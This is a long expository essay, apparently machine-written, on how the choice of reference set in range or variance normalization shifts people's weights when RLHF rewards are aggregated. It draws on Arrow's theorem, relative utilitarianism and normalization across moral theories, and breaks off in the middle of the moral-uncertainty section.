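# Choosing the set of responses over which rewards are normalized

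## Why adding up people's rewards requires a reference set

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare responses to a prompt, a statistical procedure turns the comparisons into numerical rewards, and training makes the highly rewarded responses more likely. The usual practice is to fit one set of rewards to everyone's comparisons. This works well enough when people agree, but when they disagree, some researchers estimate rewards for each person or group separately and then combine them, most simply by adding them up.

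Adding people's rewards requires a common scale, which the rewards do not come with. One person's rewards may run from −1 to 1 and another's from 0 to 500 for reasons unrelated to how much either person cares. A common fix is to rescale each person's rewards before adding them, so that everyone's rewards have the same range or variance. Both measures depend on the set of alternatives used to compute them, called the reference set here, and different reference sets give different people more influence.

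### What comparisons reveal about one person

A reward function is a rule that gives each response to a prompt a number representing how much one person, or one group, prefers it. People rarely supply such numbers themselves. The standard way to infer them, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If two responses y and y′ have rewards r(y) and r(y′), the model puts the probability that the person picks y at

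P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If y's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Fitting adjusts the rewards to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For language models, the rewards come from a neural network that outputs a single number, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

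The formula depends only on differences between rewards. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

The formula defines the unit of reward by how consistently a person chooses, since a lead of 1 always means 73%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a temperature to the model, which divides every reward difference and so controls how noisy the choices are. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference, so a simulated labeler that had ranked a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time. A person who chooses carelessly between things that matter a great deal to them can therefore leave the same record of choices as a person who chooses carefully between things that hardly matter.

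Economists can also derive numbers from people's choices between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. We offer them a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and look for the p at which they don't mind which they get. If it is 0.8, then B lies 80% of the way up from C to A. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has a utility function of this kind, and ranks lotteries by its expected value. But these choices determine only the ratios between differences in utility. The numbers 2, 0 and −8 for A, B and C fit this person's choices, and so do 120, 100 and 20. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes the function as unique "up to a positive affine transformation", meaning that we can multiply it by any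 positive number and add any constant.

This freedom is mostly harmless for a single person. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data. They argue that this matters only if those functions lead to different results when used for their intended purpose. Doubling all of one person's rewards does not change which response is best for that person, but it doubles that person's weight in a sum over several people.

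### What the case for adding leaves open

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), treats the highest average reward across people as a standard goal. It shows that pooled comparisons cannot reliably identify the response that achieves this goal, even when there are only two responses. For example, suppose three people choose y over y′ 98%, 26% and 26% of the time. Their pooled choices split evenly, just as they would if all three people were indifferent. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, y's reward is 3.9 higher than y′'s for the first person and about 1.05 lower for each of the other two, so y's total reward is higher by 1.8.

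Keeping each person's record separate removes this obstacle. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate one reward function per person. Because each person supplies little data, all the functions share one representation of the responses. They then combine the functions using a family of rules that includes the plain average. Under the average, adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change which response is chosen, but doubling them can.

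Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that many noisy comparisons by a single user would recover that user's utilities up to an additive shift, which would also fix their unit. But their model makes utilities comparable between people by using one noise parameter for all users, which amounts to assuming that two people who choose equally consistently feel equally strongly. This assumption may be reasonable, but no number of comparisons would confirm it.

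The best-known argument for adding utilities, due to the economist John Harsanyi, does not supply the missing unit either. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify summing users' utilities in alignment. The argument is that if individuals and society all have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, society is indifferent whenever every individual is, and society treats users symmetrically, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities. Giving everyone a weight of one in that sum has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale of each person's utility. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, say Harsanyi's result shows that social welfare is a weighted sum but does not identify the weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which covers bargaining among agents with different goals, interprets the theorem the same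 way.

### Range and variance as weights

Normalization fills the gap by a rule. Write rᵢ(y) for the reward that person i gives response y. Range normalization replaces it with

(rᵢ(y) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are person i's lowest and highest rewards in the reference set. The worst member of the set then scores 0 and the best scores 1. Economists call the practice of range-normalizing everybody's utilities and then summing them relative utilitarianism.

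Variance normalization replaces the reward with

(rᵢ(y) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ is the mean of person i's rewards over the reference set and σᵢ their standard deviation, so that everybody's variance comes to 1. A mean depends on how often each member occurs. Variance normalization therefore needs a reference measure, a probability for each member of the set, which range normalization does without.

Both formulas remove the arbitrary zero and unit. If all of a person's rewards double, so does their spread, and the factor of two cancels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) includes a short proof, for the variance version, that two reward functions that differ only in zero and unit become identical once you subtract each one's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

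What remains after the cancellation is a weight. The term that each formula subtracts, minᵢ or μᵢ, is the same for every response, so it raises or lowers all the totals together and cannot affect which is highest. The division does the work. Ranking responses by the normalized sum is the same as ranking them by

w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … with wᵢ = 1 / (person i's spread over the reference set)

where the spread is the range in one method and the standard deviation in the other. The factor wᵢ is person i's interpersonal weight. The wider someone's rewards spread over the reference set, the less each unit of their reward counts. At the other extreme, a person who is nearly indifferent among the members gets an enormous weight. For a person who is exactly indifferent the division fails, and Peitler and Schlag simply give that person 0 throughout.

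Some papers in this literature call rewards normalized without range-normalizing them. Gölz and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues assume only that each reward lies between 0 and 1. One person's rewards can then span the whole scale while another's run from 0.4 to 0.5, so the two people still have very unequal weights in the sum.

### An illustration: Ana and Ben

The following numbers are invented. Ana and Ben must agree on either response A or response B. Two other responses, C and D, may or may not be in the reference set.

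| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's reward | 2 | 0 | −8 | 1 |
| Ben's reward | 0 | 3 | 1 | −12 |

No sensible rule would pick C or D. Both people like B better than C, and both like A better than D.

With only A and B in the reference set, Ana's rewards have a range of 2 and Ben's have a range of 3. After range normalization, Ana's rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and Ben's are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the two responses tie with a total of 1 each.

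When C is added, Ben's range stays at 3 because his reward of 1 for C falls between his other two. Ana's range grows from 2 to 10 because C is far worse for her than A or B. Her scores become 1 for A and (0 + 8)/10 = 0.8 for B. Ben's scores are still 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins by 1.8 to 1. If D is added instead of C, Ben's range grows to 15 because D is far worse for him than A or B. His score for A rises to 12/15 = 0.8, and A wins by 1.8 to 1.

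| Reference set | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1/10 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| A, B, D | 1/2 | 1/15 | 1.8 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 1/10 | 1/15 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Neither person changes their mind about A or B anywhere in the table. Each loses influence over the choice between A and B by strongly disliking something that was never going to happen. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how people rank those two. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting assumes this condition.

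### What goes into a reference set

Picking a reference set involves three decisions, and it is easy to make one of them without noticing the others.

The weights can depend on which alternatives belong to the reference set. Under range normalization, each person's weight depends only on their highest and lowest rewards in the set, so adding to A and B a response that Ana rates between 0 and 2 and Ben rates between 0 and 3 would change neither weight. Under variance normalization, almost any addition changes the weights. If the set has only two alternatives, range normalization gives everyone who has a preference a 1 for the alternative they prefer and a 0 for the other, so the sum counts how many people prefer each one.

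Peitler and Schlag give an example in which the result depends on what the reference set contains. A monopolist either charges students and adults different prices or charges everyone the same. Different prices leave students with $10,000 of consumer surplus (what buyers would have paid beyond the price) and adults with $61,250. A uniform price leaves students with $2,500 and adults with $80,000, which is the larger total in dollars. Peitler and Schlag use every pair of prices at or above cost as the reference set. Over that set, the students' surplus can reach $40,000 and the adults' $245,000, so a dollar to the adults counts for about a sixth as much as a dollar to the students. With equal numbers in each group, different prices now win, with a total of 0.50 against about 0.39. If the reference set held only the two policies, they would tie.

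Another decision is what probability to give each response. Range normalization ignores these probabilities, but they can change the result of variance normalization. For example, the range method gives a tie when the set contains all four of Ana and Ben's responses. If A and B each have probability 25%, C has 40% and D has 10%, Ana's standard deviation is 4.47 and Ben's is 4.13. Ana's preference for A is then normalized to 2/4.47 = 0.45 and Ben's preference for B to 3/4.13 = 0.73, so B wins. If the probabilities of C and D are swapped, the set stays the same but the standard deviations become 2.79 and 6.66, and A wins by 0.72 to 0.45. With language models, such probabilities often come from whatever model generates the responses.

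The remaining decision is whether the set stays fixed or changes between decisions or stages of training. A fixed set keeps the weights fixed, so all the verdicts are consistent with a single ranking. If the set changes so that D replaces C, Ana and Ben's collective preference reverses. But a fixed set has to include alternatives that are not on offer. Normalizing over only the current menu lets one ignore everything outside it, though the ranking of two options may then change when a third drops out. Normalizing over all possible alternatives prevents such changes, but preferences about unavailable alternatives then affect the result. Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can avoid both problems while treating people alike, respecting unanimous preferences and satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

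They also warn that under an earlier theory, which leaves the reference set open, a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking the set.

### Measuring feeling or sharing out influence

Whether a given reference set is a good one depends on what normalizing is for, and people normalize with two different aims.

One aim is to estimate how strongly people really feel. On this view, there is a fact about whether A matters more to Ana than B matters to Ben, and normalization estimates it by assuming that the distance from worst to best is about equally large for everyone. This assumption is more accurate for some sets than for others. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from the economist David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers.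 If rewards are normalized over x and y alone, x wins by 4 to 1. If the set also includes, for each of the four, an outcome in which that child is the one who dies, one toy becomes a small fraction of each of their ranges. If that fraction is a hundredth, the four lose a total of 0.04 by moving from x to y, while the fifth child gains nearly 1.

Here the unavailable outcomes have the same effect as C and D had for Ana and Ben, but this time it looks like a correction. Death is plausibly about as bad for one child as for another, so it gives the five scales a common anchor. Nothing suggests that C is as bad for Ana as A is for Ben. If the aim is to estimate strength of feeling, there is a good case for using a wide set with shared extremes, and for using any outside evidence. For example, Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take over a comparison can carry information about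 how much they care. However, some doubt that there is anything to estimate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that rewards known only through pairwise comparisons have no meaningful true numerical value beyond the order they give.

The other aim is to give people equal influence by convention, much as an election gives everyone one vote however much they care about the result. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons researchers give for normalizing, and several are of this sort. Normalization keeps the outcome from favoring whoever has the largest numbers, and it stops anyone from gaining by multiplying all their reported utilities by a thousand.

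Normalization only partly protects against exaggeration, because people can still gain by misreporting their rewards for other responses in the reference set. When rewards are normalized over A, B and C, Ana loses by 1.8 to 1. If she reports 0 for C instead of −8, the range of her rewards falls back to 2 and she gets a tie. She risks nothing by doing this, because C was not going to win anyway.

On the conventional view, a nearly indifferent person is supposed to count as much as a passionate one, so it is no objection that they do. The relevant objection is that equal spread over the reference set need not mean equal influence over the decision at hand. Over A, B and C, Ana and Ben both have a range of exactly 1, yet in the choice between A and B, Ana can move the total by 0.2 and Ben by 1. This is a reason to choose a narrow set of alternatives that are really in contention, whereas the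 estimating view tends to favor a wide one. Someone who has not decided between the two aims will therefore find it hard to defend any particular set.

One guarantee holds under either aim. Aziz considers an outcome with positive utilities whose normalized total is at least some fraction of the highest possible, say 90%. No other achievable outcome could give somebody more and nobody less than this one after everyone's utility from that other outcome was cut to 90%. If one could, 90% of its total would exceed the first outcome's total, which is already at least 90% of the maximum. Rescaling anybody's utilities doesn't affect this guarantee, because the comparison is made person by person. At 100%, it becomes ordinary Pareto optimality, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A and B are both Pareto optimal, so the reference set only determines whether Ana or Ben gets their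 preferred outcome.

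## Arrow's example: scoring from the worst alternative to the best

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow pointed out that an alternative nobody wants can change which option has the highest total of normalized scores. He was discussing a proposal, which he credited to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, to score each person's worst alternative 0 and their best 1, then add up the scores. This method was named relative utilitarianism decades later. Arrow found it "extremely unsatisfactory" and gave an example with three people.

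| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third person | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0 |

With all three alternatives present, y wins. Everyone ranks z last, so Arrow thought removing it should make no difference. But without z, y becomes the worst alternative for the first two people, and their scores for it drop from 0.9 to 0. The third person's score for x drops from 0.5 to 0. The totals are now 2 for x and 1 for y, so x wins.

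The reversal comes from the change in weights, as it did with Ana and Ben. Removing z multiplies the first two people's weights by ten but only doubles the third person's. The first two people's slight preferences for x, worth 0.1 each while z was in the set, now each count as much as the third person's much larger preference for y.

*The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (Hillinger, 2005) quotes the passage and replies that Arrow overlooked a simple solution. In range voting, voters score each alternative on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1, and a sincere voter has no reason to change y's score when z withdraws. Approval voting, in which voters mark as many alternatives as they find acceptable, works similarly. If the three people approve of every alternative they score above 0.5, they all approve of y with or without z.

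This answer works only if the ends of the scale stand for something other than the best and worst alternatives on the ballot. A voter who still gives y 0.9 after z is removed must be imagining an outcome that would deserve a 0 but isn't on the ballot. In effect, Hillinger's fixed scale is a wide reference set that each voter chooses privately, and two voters may choose very different sets.

### Why no other normalization helps

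Variance normalization gives the same reversal. If x, y and z are equally probable under the reference measure, the first two people's preference for x is worth 0.22 each and the third person's preference for y is worth 1.22, so y wins. Without z, each person scores their preferred alternative 1 and the other −1, so x wins two to one.

Every method that normalizes over the menu (the alternatives on offer) must behave like this for some set of preferences. When the menu holds only x and y, people's choices between lotteries reveal only which of the two they prefer, because anyone who prefers x wants as high a chance of x as possible. A method that favors no person and no alternative must therefore give every person the same gap between the two, so the sum ranks them by majority vote. To avoid reversals, the method would have to agree with a majority vote on every pair in larger menus as well.

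Majority preferences, however, can form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with an example in which one person ranks three alternatives A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Totals cannot form a cycle, so any totals a method gives these alternatives fail to match the majority preference on at least one pair. When the other alternative is removed, that pair switches order or, if it was tied, the tie breaks.

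Rules that don't use utilities can have the same defect. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) describes a club that elects its officers by rank order, with 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a fourth. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to z's 8. All three voters prefer x to y, so y's withdrawal should not affect the result. But if y withdraws and the club gives 3, 2 and 1 points to the remaining places, x and z tie at 7.

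### From independence to dictatorship

Arrow's examples motivate independence of irrelevant alternatives but don't quite match it. The condition requires the collective ranking of x and y to stay the same under any change in people's preferences that doesn't affect how each person ranks x against y. In Arrow's three-person example, z is removed from the set of alternatives, but nobody's preferences change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same mismatch in Arrow's best-known argument for the condition, in which a candidate dies after the votes are in and Arrow asks that the result not depend on how people had ranked that candidate.

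The three-person example is easy to turn into a true violation. Suppose x, y and z all stay in the reference set, but the first two people come to like z exactly as much as y. Then y and z are both the worst alternatives on these two people's scales, so both people's scores for y fall to 0. The third person's scores don't change, and x now beats y by 2.5 to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

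Arrow's theorem says that when there are more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies independence together with four other requirements. The rule must accept every possible combination of individual rankings, always produce a collective ranking, follow any unanimous strict preference, and have no dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always prevail.

Utilities contain more information than the rankings in Arrow's theorem, but Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that using them would not avoid Arrow's result. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) credits Amartya Sen with showing that the result still holds when people have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences over lotteries. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved a version in 1977 for four or more alternatives, and Aanund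 Hylland showed in 1980 that their continuity assumption was unnecessary.

The reason is the same one that made normalization over a two-item menu fail. Without a common unit, a gap of 0.1 between x and y on one person's scale could equally be a gap of 10. The only other way to gauge its size from that person's preferences is to compare it with the gap between x or y and a third alternative, which independence rules out. That leaves only who prefers x and who prefers y, which is the information Arrow started with.

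Arrow gives a short proof for two people showing how independence leads to a dictator. Suppose that Ana prefers x to y, Ben prefers y to x, and the group sides with Ana. By independence, it must side with her whatever either of them thinks of z. Now let Ana rank the alternatives x, y, z and let Ben rank them y, z, x. The group puts x above y because it sides with Ana on that pair, and it puts y above z because both of them do. It must therefore put x above z, even though Ben disagrees. By independence again, the group sides with Ana whenever she prefers x to z and Ben prefers z to x. Repeating this step with other rankings shows that it sides with her on all the remaining pairs.

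If the group is indifferent whenever Ana and Ben disagree, it avoids siding with either of them, but it may have to ignore a preference they share. Suppose Ana ranks the alternatives x, y, z from best to worst, and Ben ranks them z, x, y. They disagree about x and z, and about y and z, so the group is indifferent within each pair. It must then also be indifferent between x and y, even though both Ana and Ben prefer x.

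### What other alternatives can reveal

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) respond by weakening independence. Their reason, given in a quotation at the start of their abstract, is that saying A prefers x to y more strongly than B prefers y to x requires knowing how each of them compares x and y with other alternatives. They describe their main change as dropping the requirement that collective preferences not depend on how strongly people prefer things.

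An example in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) shows how much that requirement rules out. One person gives f a utility of 1 and g a utility of 0, and another person does the reverse. Both give a third option, h, the same utility α, between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, h looks like an excellent compromise, with a total of 1.8 against 1 for each of the others. If α is 0.1, h is only slightly better than each person's worst option and totals 0.2. Each person ranks the options the same way in both cases, so independence requires the group's ranking to be the same too.

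Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that a rational observer must violate independence. He imagines a sympathetic observer who doesn't know what each alternative would be like for each person, and who treats people's reported rankings as evidence about it. Her preferences under uncertainty are consistent, she treats everyone symmetrically, and she never goes against a unanimous preference. By Arrow's theorem, her ranking of two alternatives must sometimes depend on how people rank other alternatives. Pearce therefore disagrees with Arrow about the dead candidate. The candidate can no longer win, but how people ranked the candidate may still help to show what they want from the survivors.

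Pearce also repeats an example from the economist Piotr Dworczak. Two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon proposes cutting it in half. Each woman most wants the baby for herself, whether or not she is the mother. Solomon decides between them based on the fact that one would rather see the baby go to her rival than see it cut in half. His choice between the two women therefore depends on how they rank a third alternative, which violates independence.

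There are strong reasons to look beyond x and y, but they are far from enough to justify range normalization. Solomon needed to know only how each woman ranked the three outcomes. He did not have to assume that the distance from best to worst was the same for both women.

### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

That assumption comes from axioms, and the central one for Dhillon and Mertens is independence of redundant alternatives, which keeps a small part of Arrow's condition. An alternative is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and the same lottery over the other alternatives. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, states the axiom for two sets of individual preferences that agree on every lottery over some group of alternatives. If all the alternatives outside the group are redundant under both sets of preferences, the collective ranking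 within the group must be the same for both.

Ana's rewards for A, B and C were 2, 0 and −8, and Ben's were 0, 3 and 1. A response worth 1 to Ana and 1.5 to Ben would be redundant, since both would find it as good as a coin toss between A and B. If they changed their minds and both found it as good as a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B, the axiom would require the group's ranking of A, B and C to stay the same. But C is not redundant, because Ana finds it worse than any lottery over A and B, so the axiom allows C to affect the choice between A and B. For the same reason, it allows z to affect the choice between x and y in Arrow's example.

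Dhillon and Mertens prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with others, including symmetry between people, a weak requirement that the group's preferences respond positively to individual ones, and continuity. Peitler and Schlag point out that the result doesn't cover groups whose members all have either identical or exactly opposed preferences.

Continuity is the least natural of the axioms. It is meant to stop small changes in people's preferences from causing jumps in the group's, but relative utilitarianism does jump in some cases. Börgers and Choo give an example in which one person scores three alternatives 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, while another scores them 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. As long as ε is positive, however small, the group strictly prefers the middle alternative, and it prefers lotteries that give that alternative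 a higher probability. When ε reaches 0, the group becomes indifferent among all lotteries. Dhillon and Mertens therefore need a more intricate version of continuity. They cannot omit it, because their other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many other people share that person's preferences.

Börgers and Choo offer a simpler derivation, which also makes it easier to see where the equal weights come from. They imagine watching a planner's choices to learn what trades the planner would accept. Suppose one percentage point of probability moves from Ben's worst alternative to his best, and one percentage point moves from Ana's best alternative to her worst. If the planner is always indifferent to this trade, for every pair of people and whatever their preferences, then the planner is a relative utilitarian.

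The derivation starts from Harsanyi's result that the planner must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights could still depend on anything, including how unusual somebody's preferences are. A separability axiom then requires that the rate at which the planner trades Ana's interests against Ben's depend only on Ana's and Ben's preferences. This rules out, for example, giving Ana extra weight because she belongs to a minority.

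Next, an invariance axiom requires that the rate stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant alternatives. If there are enough alternatives, such changes can alter where Ana places anything between her best and worst, so her weight cannot depend on those placements. The two ends are already fixed at 1 and 0, so nothing in her preferences can affect her weight, and the planner cannot give her less weight for having bad taste. Finally, symmetry between people makes all the weights equal.

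The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people. Börgers and Choo think this is reasonable, noting that there are probably more possible income tax codes than American citizens. Their proof also leaves out some combinations of preferences, and they don't know whether natural axioms would cover all of them. Dhillon had earlier argued for the same conclusion, replacing continuity with an axiom about subgroups. It says that if two groups together make up society and both prefer one lottery to another, society must prefer it too. Börgers and Choo found errors in the version she published in 1998 and don't know whether the theorem can be repaired.

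### Extensions and defenses

Brandl extends relative utilitarianism to people who disagree about facts as well as values. His rule averages their beliefs, adds their range-normalized utilities, and ranks options by the result. The rule cannot always follow a unanimous preference, because people may agree for incompatible reasons. In one of his examples, a gamble succeeds for one person in one state of the world and for a second person in the other state. Each is 90% sure that the state that favors them will occur, so both rate the gamble at 0.9. The alternative is a sure thing, worth 0.9 to the first person and 0.8 to the second. The first is indifferent and the second prefers the gamble, but under their averaged beliefs the two states are equally likely and the gamble is worth only 0.5 to each. Brandl therefore requires collective preferences to agree with individual ones only where the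 disagreement about facts makes no difference. He uses a version of the redundancy axiom to equalize the ranges.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule without comparing different sets of preferences. They add one axiom to Harsanyi's: if two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent, society must be indifferent too. The strength of a person's preference is the distance between the two lotteries on that person's 0–1 scale. Suppose Ana finds one lottery as good as an 80% chance of her best outcome (with her worst outcome otherwise) and the other as good as a 50% chance. Her preference has strength 0.3, and it exactly offsets Ben's preference of strength 0.3 for the other lottery.

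This axiom uses the 0–1 scale to define equal strength, so the theorem cannot be an independent argument for that scale. Karni and Weymark acknowledge this. They call their use of the scale a normative judgment and accept that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Börgers and Choo describe what a planner's choices would reveal if the planner followed their axioms, but they don't address whether a planner should follow them.

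The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the 0–1 rule more directly in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), as a way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied. Anyone who gets their top alternative has fully satisfied preferences, and anyone who gets their bottom alternative has wholly unsatisfied ones. On this view, the ends of the scale are the same for everyone by definition, and there is no further question of whether one person's best is better than another's. But Hausman thinks the rule compares well-being poorly, and he takes this as a reason to deny that well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

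Hausman's argument is therefore of little use for estimating how strongly people feel. It fits better with the aim of giving people equal influence, but other scales could also be said to do that. Sen mentions one in which each person's worst alternative scores 0 and each person's scores add up to 1.

### Listing every conceivable outcome

Dhillon and Mertens can answer Arrow's original complaint by normalizing over a fixed set of all possible alternatives, so y beats x by 2.8 to 2.5 whether or not z is available. The set must already contain every alternative that could ever become available for this to always work.

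Somebody has to draw up that set, and the theorems leave open who does it and how. Arrow starts from all the alternatives that "could conceivably be presented to the chooser". In economics, he takes each alternative to be a complete description of who owns what, who does what work and what the community does collectively, including putting up statues. Under one version of the axioms that Peitler and Schlag propose, every possible alternative counts, so a planner can't handpick the relevant ones. But they too start from a given set of possible alternatives, so the planner may still influence what counts as possible.

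A single extreme outcome can change the result. Suppose someone adds a fourth outcome, w, to Arrow's x, y and z. The first two people find w exactly as bad as z, but the third finds it much worse, at −4 on their original scale, where y is 1 and z is 0. That person's range grows from 1 to 5, so the normalized gap between x and y shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. The totals become 2.9 for x and 2.8 for y, and x wins. Any value for w below −1.5 would reverse the original result.

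If all three people put w at −4 on their original scales, everyone's weight falls to a fifth of what it was, and y wins again by 2.96 to 2.9. Adding an extreme outcome is harmless if it stretches everyone's range in the same proportion. Otherwise it shifts influence away from the people who dread the outcome most relative to how much they care about everything else. If somebody's utilities have no lower limit, the range method gives that person no weight. Brandl avoids this by assuming utilities are bounded.

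The axioms don't prevent this. Independence of redundant alternatives compares different preferences over the same set of possible alternatives, so it doesn't link the ranking for one set to the ranking for a larger one. Even if it did, w would not be redundant, because the third person finds it worse than everything else. A critic could accept every axiom, agree that relative utilitarianism is the right rule, and still reject the result because the list of alternatives was wrong.

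It is also unclear which preferences the list should cover. Arrow imagines a person who objects to factory smoke ruining his grounds and also has an extreme distaste for the existence of heathenism in Central Africa. Arrow points out that nothing in the form of these preferences shows which of them ought to count, and says that deciding this is itself a value judgment. Under range normalization, the decision about one preference also affects the other. If distant heathenism belongs in the set and the person finds it worse than anything else there, his objection to the smoke carries less weight.

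Including a shared catastrophe can improve the comparison, as in the kindergarten example, but only if it is about equally bad for everyone. Pearce thinks it unlikely but possible that the sick child is so depressed that she barely prefers life to death. If recovery and death were her best and worst outcomes, range normalization would stretch even this faint preference across the full scale from 0 to 1.

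For a language model, the set of all conceivable outcomes might contain every text the model could produce in response to a prompt. Most of these texts would be gibberish, and some would be vile. In a dispute over two ordinary answers, each person's weight would then depend partly on how much they disliked the worst possible text. Developers could not learn this by asking people to compare typical responses.

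One way to avoid such a list is to shrink the reference set, for instance by leaving out anything that everybody likes less than some available alternative. Another is to normalize over the menu, which Peitler and Schlag show to be the only possibility under a different weakening of Arrow's assumptions. They defend it with Sen's example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. What is available can affect what it is decent to choose, and perhaps what is fair to a group. Peitler and Schlag still require that the ranking stay the same when an alternative is removed, provided that each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over those that remain. The lottery can differ from person to person, so the condition covers any alternative that each person places between their best and worst remaining alternatives, or level with one of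 them. Arrow's z falls outside those limits for everyone, and removing it still changes the winner from y to x under their menu-based rule.

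## Moral theories: normalizing within one decision or across all

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right faces the same problem as someone adding up other people's rewards. Suppose a policy would halve average well-being but quadruple the population. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, favors the policy because the sum would double. Average utilitarianism opposes it. Someone who finds both theories plausible might want to know under which one the choice matters more, but the theories measure value in different units and neither includes a way to convert between them.

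Several philosophers recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its scores on each theory, weighted by one's credence (degree of belief) in that theory. This is the same sum as before, with theories in place of people, so a credence of 0.4 in a theory has the same effect as 40% of a population sharing its scores. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) therefore treat the two problems together in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, asking which statistic to equalize and over which options.

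### Lockhart's rule

In a 2000 book, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization over the options available in a given decision. Under his "principle of equity among moral theories", each theory's best available option counts as equally right, and each theory's worst counts as equally wrong. If a theory rates all the options the same, they all count as maximally right on that theory.

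*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates Lockhart's rule with two equally credible theories. One scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other at 0, 90 and 100. The rule rescales the second theory's scores to 0, 9 and 10. B then has an expected score of 9, while A and C have 5 each, so the rule selects B as a compromise.

This is relative utilitarianism with the current menu as the reference set, so removing an unwanted option can change the winner, as it did in Arrow's example. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects to this dependence on the menu. He also argues that the rule is arbitrary, can assign inconsistent values, and can lead a person to take a worse course of action than another they could have taken.

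Lockhart defended the rule as fair to competing theories, comparing it to an election that counts every vote equally. Sepielli replied, as MacAskill and colleagues report, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a situation, the calculation should reflect that. This reply is much weaker when the scores belong to Ana and Ben, who could reasonably complain about having less influence than others.

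### How narrow methods produce cycles

Lockhart's rule is a narrow method, which equalizes the theories' scales separately within each decision. A broad method equalizes them once, across all the decisions a person might face. The terms come from Amartya Sen. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad methods, partly because every narrow method can produce a cycle of choices. Their proof uses three options and three theories, with the credence in each theory in parentheses.

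| | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, every narrow method must put the same distance between them on every theory. The method then amounts to a majority vote, as it does for people's rewards over a two-item menu, except that each theory's vote is weighted by the credence in that theory.

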